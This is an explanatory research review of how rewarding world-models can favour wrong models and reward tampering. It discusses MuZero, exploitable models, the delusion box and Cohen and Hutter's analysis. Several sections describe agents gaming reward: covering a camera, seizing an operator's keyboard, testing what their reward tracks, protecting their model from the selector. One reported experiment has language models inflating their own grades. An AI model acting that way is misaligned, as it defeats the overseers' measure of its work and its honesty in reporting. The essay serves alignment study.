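Both models predict 8 parcels for a robot that always turns left. A planner using the false model always sends the robot left, and the robot unloads 8 parcels on average, as predicted, so its runs never show that the other corridor is better. If a model instead predicted 9 parcels from a corridor that really yields 3, the planner would send the robot there and the reward would drop. Reward therefore exposes optimistic errors sooner than pessimistic ones. If the true model is also a candidate, it earns 9 and selection by reward keeps it, but the false model's own results give no reason to look for it.

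### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when two models are interchangeable for a planner. Many planners estimate a policy's value by repeatedly looking one step ahead: they take the expected reward for the next action and add the value of wherever that action leads. For a model $M$, a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that gives every state a number, this step is

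$$\mathcal{T}^{M}_{\pi} v(s) = \mathbb{E}_{M,\pi}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \,\right],$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Two models $M$ and $M'$ are value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if

$$\mathcal{T}^{M}_{\pi} v = \mathcal{T}^{M'}_{\pi} v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

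Let $v$ be 10 for the open bay and 0 for the blocked one, and ignore discounting. At the junction, both models give $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$ for the policy of always turning left, so they are value equivalent for that policy and $v$. If we add the policy of always turning right to $\Pi$, the models give 9 and 3 for it and are no longer equivalent.

Every policy or function we add is one more condition to meet, so the set of models equivalent to the true one can only shrink or stay the same. Grimm and colleagues worked out how fast. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, a model has 360 free numbers: for each of the 40 combinations of state and action it needs ten probabilities, and the tenth follows from the other nine. With $m$ policies and $k$ functions, none of them redundant, the number of free numbers left is at most

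$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big),$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With a single policy this bound never falls below 300, however many functions we add, because one policy can't tell us about the separate effects of all four actions. With four policies and ten functions it reaches zero, and only the true model is left. Ten states are very few, though. The number of functions needed is the number of states, which is astronomical in a game that a program plays from screen images.

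Most of those functions also have nothing to do with reward. One might be 1 when the corridor lights are green and 0 otherwise, which would rule out the parcel robot's model with the wrong lights. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore studied a weaker condition, which requires only that the two models give the same expected return from every state for each policy in $\Pi$. Under this condition, the set doesn't shrink to the true model even if $\Pi$ contains every possible policy, because the model with the wrong lights still qualifies.

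This does not hurt a planner, since Grimm and colleagues prove that the best policy under any of the remaining models is also best in reality. The models only need to be right about every policy that never chooses at random. But leaving out even one of these policies can break the guarantee if it is the only optimal one. The false model at the junction fails in this way, because it is right about turning left but wrong about the best policy.

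So we can't call such a model accurate without saying what it is accurate about. Yu and colleagues want researchers to write a "decision contract" that declares in advance which policies, value functions and outcomes a model has to get right. A long enough list might force the model to be accurate about nearly everything, as *General agents contain world models* (2025) and *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) argue for agents that master many goals.

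### What MuZero's model gets wrong

DeepMind's MuZero reached superhuman strength at Go, chess, shogi and many Atari video games while planning with a model it had learned itself. The model encodes the current screen or board. For each move the planner considers, it predicts the next encoding and the reward, and other networks predict the eventual return and which moves look promising. Training compares these predictions with the rewards and returns that followed and with the moves the search preferred, but never with the next screen. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, this training lowers an upper limit on the model's errors about the value of policies. This makes MuZero a good test of how accurate a model becomes when only value matters.

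In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and Oliehoek (2023) compared MuZero's models with the real dynamics of Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander, and the Atari game Breakout. They measured how far the model's predicted total reward over a given number of steps was from the true total.

The model's errors for the policy MuZero was following were close to zero over the shortest horizons. They grew steadily up to the longest horizon used in training, which was ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. Over 50 steps they were much larger. So the model was not value equivalent even for the policy that had produced its training data.

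MuZero's model was less accurate for unfamiliar behaviour. He et al. tried all 256 possible sequences of eight actions in Cart Pole, and every sequence of four in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error about it. They also used models from early in training to evaluate the better policies that the same agent learned later, and the errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits planning, because a planner can't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it will earn more reward. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

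MuZero plays well anyway, and He and colleagues found that this is partly because its planner normally concentrates on moves that the policy network suggests. These suggestions keep the search close to familiar moves, where the model is more accurate. When they removed the suggestions, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but much less well than planning with the real dynamics. These were small agents, and the Breakout ones had only a fraction of the training that DeepMind gave the original, so the errors may differ in size in a full-scale MuZero.

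Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained a decoder that turns MuZero's encodings back into pictures. In Go and the board game Gomoku, the predicted boards were right for the first few moves and blurred by the twentieth. In Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, small moving objects such as the ball and the ghosts went wrong first, and the predictions drifted from the real game beyond the five steps used in training. The decoder was trained as part of these models, which pushed their encodings to represent the screen, so an ordinary MuZero may well represent it less faithfully.

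How much the model's errors hurt play depended on the game and the length of the planner's search. A search averages the predicted values of many imagined positions, and in Go the overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled. Longer searches kept improving play in Go and Gomoku. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the planner ran thousands of simulations per move, possibly because deeper searches rely more on the model's least accurate predictions.

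### When the training formula prefers the wrong model

MuZero's errors could come from too little data. But in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove that a model that makes random predictions can go wrong even with unlimited data if engineers train it with the usual value-based formulas. They call these formulas uncalibrated, meaning that the model with the best score may not get the values right.

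The simplest such formula draws one next state $\hat{x}$ from the model, looks up the next state $x'$ that really followed, and takes the squared difference between their values. Since the two draws are independent, the expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(\hat{x}) - V(x'))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}\,V(\hat{x}) - \mathbb{E}\,V(x')\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var} V(\hat{x}) + \operatorname{Var} V(x').$$

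The first term on the right is the error engineers want to remove. The last term depends only on the world, so no model can change it. The middle term penalises the model for being uncertain, even when the world is uncertain.

At the junction, turning left leads to the open bay with probability 0.8. The table gives the expected loss (lower is better) for three models of that corridor. The third model predicts a partly blocked bay where the robot always unloads 8 parcels, although no such bay exists.

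| Model's prediction after turning left | Predicted value | Error in the mean, squared | Variance of the model | Variance of the world | Expected loss | Loss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open bay with probability 0.8 (true) | 8 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Open bay for certain | 10 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| Imaginary bay worth 8, for certain | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The true model scores worst of the three. If the imaginary bay isn't an option, training selects the model that treats the open bay as certain and so predicts 10 parcels instead of 8.

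Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing at least two next states from the model, estimating the variance of their values, and subtracting it. The true model then scores better than the one that always predicts the open bay. It only ties with the one that predicts the imaginary bay, because the corrected formula still compares only average values. Voelcker and colleagues also prove that, under certain continuity conditions, a model without randomness can always predict the average value one step ahead correctly, even in a random world. MuZero's model has no randomness, so the fault that the correction fixes doesn't explain the errors that He and colleagues measured.

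MuZero's formula has a further problem when the model is random, because it trains the value estimates along with the model. Even a perfect model may sample the blocked bay when the robot really reached the open one, and the formula then pulls the blocked bay's value towards 10. Over many runs, both bays end up valued at 8, which is the correct average but not the correct value of either bay. Subtracting the variance doesn't guarantee the right value for each state, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected formula only for the model and learning the values separately.

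In 1,000 small random worlds, the corrected formula gave the lowest error in predicted value, except in nearly deterministic worlds. It clearly improved MuZero-style training on simulated humanoid robots, but made less difference on simulated dogs. A model without randomness, which doesn't need the correction, got the best results on the humanoid tasks. The flaw therefore matters most to engineers who want a model with randomness for other reasons, such as building it on a language model.

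### A model that nobody trained to predict

MuZero's model learns to predict rewards and returns, but the models in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019) had no prediction target at all. At each step, the agent received the real observation only with some probability, such as 10%. Otherwise it received its model's output, computed from the previous observation and the action. Nothing in the input showed whether it was real. An optimiser adjusted the policy and the model together to raise the real reward. This is close to selection by reward, since nothing in training compared the model's output with the real observations.

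In one task, the agent had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it there. It managed this while seeing only a tenth of the frames, and succeeded about half the time when it saw a twentieth. To find out what the models had learned, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside them, then tested those policies on the real task. The best models came from agents that had seen about 3% to 5% of the frames. Agents that saw more didn't need a model, so they never developed a useful one.

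Even the useful models were wrong in places. In one, the pole balanced at a tilt. A policy trained in that model could swing the real pole up, but the pole eventually fell over. This didn't stop the original agent, because balancing an almost upright pole is easy and occasional observations of the real pole were enough to correct the error. The model was more accurate for the swing-up, which is harder.

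In another task, the agent moved around a grid, collecting apples and avoiding fires. When it moves right, everything in view should shift left. A typical model predicted the shift correctly for moves down and right, but not for moves up or left. The agent didn't need to move up or left, because it could find plenty of apples by going down and right. A larger network, with 10,650 parameters instead of 1,201, earned somewhat less reward and learned transitions that nobody could interpret. In a car-racing game, the agent could drive with 70% of the frames missing. Its model correctly predicted small sideways movements of the car and anticipated some bends, but after a long time without a real frame it predicted a turn that wasn't there.

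On the pole task, these models were better for training new policies than a model of the same size trained to predict the next observation. The advantage disappeared once the predictive model was ten times as wide. A small network has to leave something out, and reward is a good guide to what it can omit. With more capacity, there is less reason to accept the inaccuracies that reward introduces.

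A model's accuracy may also have little to do with why an agent succeeds. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents got better at their tasks when they were rewarded for predicting the next state correctly. Repeating the training with mismatched targets, which rewarded the agents for matching the wrong observation, made the predictions much less accurate, but a substantial part of the improvement remained.

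### Reversed rankings

The false model at the junction correctly predicts that the robot will unload 8 parcels if it turns left, which is the policy its planner chooses. But it predicts only 3 parcels for turning right, when the robot would actually unload 9, so it ranks the two policies in the wrong order. The exploitability gap that Yu and colleagues recommend reporting would not reveal this error, because the model's prediction for the chosen policy is correct.

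*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes such reversals the definition of a bad model. Two models $M$ and $M'$ are exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$V_M(\pi) > V_M(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad V_{M'}(\pi') > V_{M'}(\pi).$$

This is Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable rewards, with two models in place of two reward functions.

The paper's main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains some policy and all others whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. On such a set, a false model must either rank all the policies correctly, give them all the same value, or reverse the order of at least one pair. It can't tie some policies that actually differ in value and still order the rest correctly.

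The proof uses the fact that a policy's value changes smoothly with its action probabilities. If a small change raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies just before and just after that change are a reversed pair. If there is no such change anywhere in the set, the same changes count as improvements under both models, so the models rank all policies alike. The theorem still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that rarely act at random.

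The theorem doesn't cover finite sets of policies, such as the three policies of a selector with three models. Skalse and colleagues' guarantee for finite sets doesn't carry over from rewards to world-models, and what could replace it is an open question. But the planner often searches a very large set of policies, and the theorem does apply there.

A reversal may be too small to matter, so the paper also defines a graded version. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if each prefers a different policy of some pair by more than $\varepsilon$. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the two models' predictions for any state and action, measured as the amount of probability that one of them puts in the wrong place. No reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ is possible as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps ahead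 that count, is no longer than

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

If the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability and we tolerate reversals of up to 1, this safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires a model that is a hundred times as accurate. No better formula is possible without further assumptions, because reversals do become that large in some worlds, though they are smaller in most. In one of the paper's examples, with an effective horizon of 10, $\delta$ was 0.81 and the largest reversal found was 0.66. In another, $\delta$ was lower, at 0.64, but the largest reversal was 4.35. The size of a model's worst error is therefore a poor guide to how badly it misranks policies, unless that error is tiny.

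Keeping $\delta$ tiny is difficult for a model shaped by reward, because $\delta$ covers every state and action, including the ones the policy avoids. The false model at the junction has no error on the left and an error of 0.6 on the right, which would reduce the safe horizon to 2.3 steps. To find that error, somebody has to send the robot down the right-hand corridor, which its policy would never take.

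## How does selection by reward favour tampering and self-delusion?

The false model at the junction reduced the robot's reward, but that reward still accurately reflected the number of parcels. When the robot held up the poster, it received more reward even though the bin was empty. An agent can also interfere with its reward channel in other ways.

### Three routes to unearned reward

An agent can earn reward without doing its task by altering the reward signal, altering the observations that determine the reward, or replacing everything it observes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the program that computes the reward from tampering with that program's inputs. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves, and a capable agent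 could use it to set its own score. A self-driving car would be tampering with inputs if it used a bug in its GPS receiver to make itself appear to be at its destination, then stopped driving.

Everitt and colleagues count the delusion box as tampering with inputs. Treating the box separately helps when assessing accuracy, because the three routes leave the agent with different amounts of evidence about the world.

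| Route | What the parcel robot might do | What it can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the reward signal | Overwrite the count with 10 | Everything, including the empty bin |
| Altering the observations that determine the reward | Hold a poster in front of the bin camera | Everything except the bin |
| Replacing all its observations | Feed itself images of a full bin and a tidy warehouse | Nothing real |

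An agent can be discouraged from tampering if doing so also blocks its own view of the world. If the robot steers by the same camera that counts the parcels, the poster makes its other work harder. Everitt and colleagues point out that this deterrent disappears when the agent and the reward program use different sensors.

*MONA* (2025) includes a small simulated example, Camera Dropbox, in which an agent must push a block into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a block going in. The agent earns 1 for each block and loses 0.01 for each step. If the agent first pushes a block in front of the camera, the episode doesn't end and it can collect more than one reward. Each extra reward offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps, so the detour is worthwhile on any small grid.

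### The delusion box

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an altered reward as $r = d(\check r)$, where $\check r$ is the reward before any interference and $d$ is the change the agent has made to it. If a sensor is stuck at 1, $d$ returns 1 for every input. "Wireheading" is a common name for such tampering, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains.

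Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, had applied the same idea to everything the agent observes. In their set-up, an inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, which passes through the delusion box before it reaches the agent:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

The agent writes the program $d_t$ itself. Each of its actions has two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$, where $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action in the inner environment. At the start, $d$ leaves every observation unchanged.

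Ring and Orseau considered four variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. The variants differ only in what they try to maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Total reward, between 0 and 1 per step | Sets its reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal as early as possible, judged by its observations | Produces the observations that count as success |
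| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it has learned about its environment by a distant date | Doesn't use it consistently |

Let $P$ be the probability that the reward-seeking agent gives to the existence of a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. The argument compares its average reward per step under the two choices:

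1. If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 if there is one and at least 0 if there isn't. The value of this choice is at least $P$.
2. If it does ordinary work, it gets $\bar r$ if there is a box. If there isn't, it might get as much as 1. The value of this choice is at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$.
3. The agent therefore uses the box once $P > P\bar r + 1 - P$, which rearranges to

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

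For $\bar r = 0.5$, the threshold is $1/1.5$, or two thirds. A robot that can bin 8 out of 10 parcels has $\bar r = 0.8$ and a threshold of five sixths. Doing the job better raises the threshold, but the threshold stays below 1 unless honest work already earns the maximum reward. Because the box exists, exploration can bring $P$ as close to 1 as necessary.

The agent may well start using the box sooner, because step 2 assumes that honest work would earn the maximum reward in a world without a box. If honest work earns $\bar r$ in either world, the agent uses the box as soon as $P$ exceeds $\bar r$, which is one half in the example.

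A goal-seeking agent will use the box at a much lower $P$, because the value of reaching its goal halves with every step of delay. Suppose three observations in a row would count as success and the real job takes ten steps. Faking success is then worth at least $P \times 2^{-3}$ and doing the job is worth $2^{-10}$, so the agent uses the box if $P$ is above 1/128.

Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems with proofs. The argument about the reward-seeking agent is hard to dispute if the agent maximises observed reward and can learn about the box. The arguments about the prediction-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents rely on looser reasoning about which environments an agent would rule out.

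Despite the name "delusion box", the reward-seeking agent has no false beliefs. It knows about the box, writes the box's program, and correctly predicts a reward of 1. It can exploit the box and remain accurate because it only has to alter the reward and can let the rest of each observation through. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they stop receiving information about the world.

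### Paying for predictions or for knowledge

An agent whose goal is to predict correctly, instead of to get reward, can still have a use for false observations, because the easiest observations to predict are ones it has chosen itself.

Each time an ideal predictor makes a mistake, it rules out at least half of the environments it still considers possible, weighted by probability. Finding an environment with a prior probability of 1/1024 therefore takes about ten mistakes. If the environments that contain a delusion box have a combined prior probability of 1/8, the agent needs only about three mistakes to become confident that it is in one of them. It can then program the box to output only zeros, predict zeros, and never make another mistake, but it learns nothing more about the inner environment.

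The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many environments as it can. It leaves the box alone because zeros that it produced itself can't rule out any environment with a box in it, whereas observations from the inner environment can.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that this depends on the box being unable to produce random observations. Ring and Orseau's agent seeks improbable observations, and any particular random sequence is improbable. In *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents on small grids, three agents started next to a tile that emits random observations. Two that seek improbable observations stopped exploring and watched the tile constantly. The third, which seeks changes in its own beliefs, ignored the tile and explored normally.

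The third agent maximises information gain, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines as the difference between the agent's uncertainty before and after an observation. Each toss of a coin that the agent knows to be fair is unpredictable, but it gives the agent no information about which environment it is in. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), an information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. The robot at the junction lacked this knowledge about the right-hand corridor. However, the third agent will move parcels only when it can learn something from doing so.

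### Computing reward from the world-model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to keep a useful goal while avoiding the delusion box. The agent infers a model of its environment from its observations and actions, then judges success by the state of the environment in that model. Putting a false image in front of its camera doesn't change the world, so an agent with a good model has no reason to do it. Hibbard supported the proposal with two worked examples, not a general proof.

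The parcel robot's planner already works this way, yet the deluded model still led it to the poster, so the design depends on the model's accuracy. Hibbard (2013) acknowledges this in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, with the example of somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and is shot while trying to dry their hair. Hibbard regards such failures as much simpler than wireheading, but selection by observed reward connects the two, because it can favour a model whose errors lead to tampering. Hibbard's design therefore needs a selector that uses something other than observed reward.

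Replacing the model can also change the agent's goal. Everitt and colleagues consider a program that computes reward from the agent's internal beliefs. One model might represent 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If somebody swaps the models without changing the reward program, the agent will pursue the opposite goal. An agent that takes such changes into account may therefore have a reason to protect its current model from the selector. Everitt and colleagues show how to remove this incentive by having the agent plan as if its current model will choose all its future actions. The reward program must still interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is done.

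Ring and Orseau found a similar incentive in the reward-seeking agent. In a simple case where the environment can overwrite the agent's code, an agent with a delusion box gets the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is survival.

### Two models of where reward comes from

Ring and Orseau's agents tamper because they already know that they can. If an agent is still choosing between world-models, the choice itself can make it switch from doing its task to tampering.

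Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, imagine an agent whose operator types its reward at a keyboard. In one of the agent's models, the reward equals the operator's satisfaction with the agent's behaviour, and in another it equals the number typed. The agent's planner maximises whatever reward the current model predicts. The figures in the table are illustrative, and the last row shows the agent interfering.

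| What the agent does | Operators' satisfaction | Number typed | Prediction of the satisfaction model | Prediction of the keyboard model | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Poor work | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Seizes the keyboard and types 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both models fit all the data until somebody interferes with the keyboard, so a single act of interference can distinguish them when a longer record of ordinary work can't. Suppose the agent starts by giving the keyboard model a probability of only 1%, and under the satisfaction model there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a reward of 1 when the operators are unhappy. After the last row, the probability of the keyboard model rises to about 91%. Selection by reward also favours the keyboard model, since no policy earns more than typing 1 at every step.

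Selection by accuracy doesn't help here, because the keyboard model describes the observed reward more accurately. An agent that adopts it exploits the reward using an accurate model. The operators meant the reward to represent their satisfaction, but the agent can't observe what they meant. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent may conclude that the operators wanted the reward itself to be sent, and that no observation can refute this.

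The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes a test an agent could run. A box displays a number for how good the world is, a camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. The agent puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera to find out which of the two its reward follows.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen lists several conditions under which an agent would run such a test. The agent has to form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would, understand the value of information, find both models reasonably plausible, and have a way to test them without giving up much. Cohen thinks a chess program would fail the plausibility condition, since "I am rewarded for winning" is a far simpler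 model than one that includes the Earth and a computer running the game.

When the conditions hold, a slight suspicion may be enough to justify a test. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.5 per step, control of the keyboard would yield 1, and an agent that runs a test forgoes one step's reward. If the agent gives the keyboard model a probability of 1%, the test has an expected gain of $0.01 \times 0.5$ for each remaining step, against a loss of 0.5. The test is worthwhile if more than about 100 steps remain. Ring and Orseau's threshold of two thirds was for an agent that chose between the box and ordinary work and had no quick test available. This calculation leaves out any punishment for being caught, which could make the test much less attractive.

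The operators might try to rule out the camera model by holding up the paper themselves and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". But Cohen points out that the agent can change the model to "reward is what the camera sees, unless somebody presses the button". The revised model also fits the new data, though its extra complexity makes it somewhat less plausible.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) uses complexity more systematically. During each episode, its agent can affect only the contents of a room. A model in which reward also depends on the agent's effects on the outside world should need more memory than one that covers only the room. With a large enough penalty on memory, the agent should dismiss models that give it a reason to interfere outside. The penalty favours the model the designers want on grounds other than reward or fit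 to past data, but it relies on the assumption that models of the outside world need more memory.

Selection by reward can lead to tampering even if no agent runs a deliberate test. The selector tries every candidate in the real environment, and a candidate's policy may interfere with the reward channel by chance. If each of 200 candidates has an independent 1% chance of interfering, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. The selector keeps that candidate if tampering earns more than honest work, whether its model is as accurate as the keyboard model or as wrong as the one that equates a poster with a full bin. Selection can therefore produce an agent that uses Ring and Orseau's box without knowing that it exists, whereas an agent like theirs has to believe in the box before using it.

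### Acting on the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter's remedy is to keep several models and plan for the worst of them. The agent ranks its models by how probable they are given the data, and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a fixed level $\beta$, such as 95%. It then judges each policy by the lowest return that any of these models predicts, and follows the policy whose lowest return is highest:

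$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_M(\pi),$$

where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models it has kept.

Suppose the keyboard model has a probability of 0.8 and the satisfaction model 0.2.

| Policy | Return under the satisfaction model | Return under the keyboard model | Average, weighted by probability | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
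| Seize the keyboard | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the average seizes the keyboard. A pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.95$ keeps both models, since neither reaches 95% alone, and works honestly. It also has no reason to test which model is right, because the satisfaction model predicts a low reward for the test. But this protection depends on the satisfaction model staying in the set. If an accident with the keyboard raised the keyboard model's probability to 0.97, the agent would plan with that model alone and seize the keyboard.

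Cohen and Hutter offer this account of wireheading as an informal argument, but they also prove a more general result. For any event that has never happened, such as the agent touching the keyboard, there is a model that matches the real world until the event and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. No past observation counts against it. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep this model in the set, the worst-case value of causing the event is zero, so the agent avoids causing it. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

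$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w},$$

where $w$ is the prior probability of the true model and $c$ is the prior probability of the zero-reward model divided by $w$. The result covers events that the designers never thought of, provided that recognising them isn't too complex a computation for the agent's class of models.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If $w$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 0.1, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.99999$. Cohen and Hutter note that $w$ could be considerably higher if the agent first learned from a long period of actions chosen by a human mentor.

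Pessimism also discourages exploration. At the junction, a pessimistic robot that considers both models plausible would assume that turning right yields the 3 parcels the false model predicts, so it would keep turning left and never find out which model is correct. Cohen and Hutter therefore let the agent hand some decisions to the mentor, who might turn right. They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often, but they give no limit on how long this takes. The proof requires the true environment to be among the candidate models. The agent also needs computations that are infeasible unless the set of models is very simple, and Cohen says on Hear This Idea that building a practical version has been "tricky".

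### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, test what happens when a learner controls its own reward. They first prove that if tampering always earns the maximum reward of 1, and honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ per step, then tampering now is better than honest work by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$. Because their agent can always tamper, it doesn't need to estimate the probability that a box exists.

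For the experiment, they trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. An external score measured the answers, which for summaries depended on their overlap with a reference text. Each training run had 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What determines the reward |
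|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The external score |
| Honest | Yes | The external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20, so the self-grading model received nearly five times as much reward for much worse summaries.

The honest condition, in which the self-grade didn't determine the reward, helps to separate tampering from ordinary overconfidence. On summaries, the average self-grade exceeded the average external score by about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and about 0.55 in the honest condition, so control over the reward accounts for only part of the inflation. On film reviews, the gap was about 0.20 in the selfgrade condition. In the honest condition, it was near zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic.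 Tampering didn't always replace doing the task, since Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

The experiment is good evidence that reward can teach a learner to exploit a channel it controls, at least when that only requires writing a high number. It is much weaker evidence about world-models, because the training method, REINFORCE, involves no planner and no choice between world-models. REINFORCE makes outputs more likely when they bring more reward than usual, so the models being trained could learn to write high grades without representing where the reward came from.

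A high grade also doesn't show that the model misjudged its summary. In the selfgrade condition, a higher grade meant more reward, so a model that knew its summary was bad had the same reason to write a 1. Africa and Ting could have learned more about what the models believed by asking them to judge the same summaries after training, when their grades no longer affected reward. Even the honest condition rewarded only good answers, not accurate grades, so the models had little reason to correct their remaining overconfidence.

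## What happened when rules were bred for payoff instead of accuracy?

From 1980 to the mid-1990s, most researchers working on learning classifier systems bred small rules for the reward they brought in. Many then switched to breeding rules for accurate predictions. The switch let researchers compare the two kinds of selection on similar programs and tasks, though nobody had planned it as an experiment. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski cites this history when arguing for a predictive layer that reward can't reshape.

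A learning classifier system is a population of if-then rules. Each rule has a condition, such as 1#1, which matches the inputs 101 and 111 because # stands for either digit. A genetic algorithm copies the fittest rules, recombines and mutates the copies, and deletes weaker rules to make room. The definition of fitness therefore determines which kinds of rules the algorithm favors.

John Holland, who invented the genetic algorithm, introduced learning classifier systems in 1976. The first working version, from 1978, already took accuracy into account, according to Bull's *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (2014). A rule's fitness was the reward it predicted, but the system sharply reduced any prediction that had turned out too high. This version learned simple mazes but struggled to keep more than a few different rules. Holland's 1980 redesign gave each rule a single number,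 its strength, which depended on the average payoff it received. Bull thinks, with hindsight, that this was perhaps the most significant difference between the two designs.

### The bucket brigade

Reward often arrives long after the actions that made it possible. Holland's method for sharing it out takes its name from a line of people passing buckets of water to a fire. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, describes these steps:

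1. Every rule whose condition matches the current messages makes a bid, $b = c\,r\,s$, where $s$ is the rule's strength, $r$ measures how specific its condition is, and $c$ is a small constant such as 1/8.
2. The highest bidders act. Each subtracts its bid from its strength and posts a message that other rules can respond to.
3. The bid goes to the rules whose messages the winner responded to, in equal shares.
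4. When the environment pays a reward, all the rules active at that moment share it equally.

A rule that sets up a successful action thus receives credit from the rule that takes the action, and the system doesn't have to record long sequences. But the process is slow, because credit moves back one step each time the sequence is repeated. A rule that acts ten steps before the reward receives its share after about ten repetitions. A rule that stays active from the start of a plan to its end can shorten this delay.

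A rule's strength stops changing when its bid equals its average income. Suppose one rule drives the parcel robot to the bin and posts the message "ready". A second rule, which requires both that message and a view of the bin, drops the parcel and earns 100. In the long run the second rule bids 100, and the first rule receives that amount.

A third rule might post "ready" without driving anywhere. Holland describes such a rule as trying to "parasitize" the rule that supplies its payoff. If the robot is at the bin one time in five, the parasite receives 20 on average, its bid falls to 20, and it loses to the driving rule. Holland expected parasites to die out this way, but offered the case as an illustration, without an experiment.

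The parasite does better if it posts its message while the driving rule is also active. Both have then sent the message that the second rule responds to, so each receives 50, although only the driving rule moved the robot. Holland mentions this case as "more interesting" and leaves it aside. Step 4 allows something similar, because a rule can share in a reward just by being active when the reward arrives. Posting false messages lowers a rule's strength only when it also lowers the amount the rule receives.

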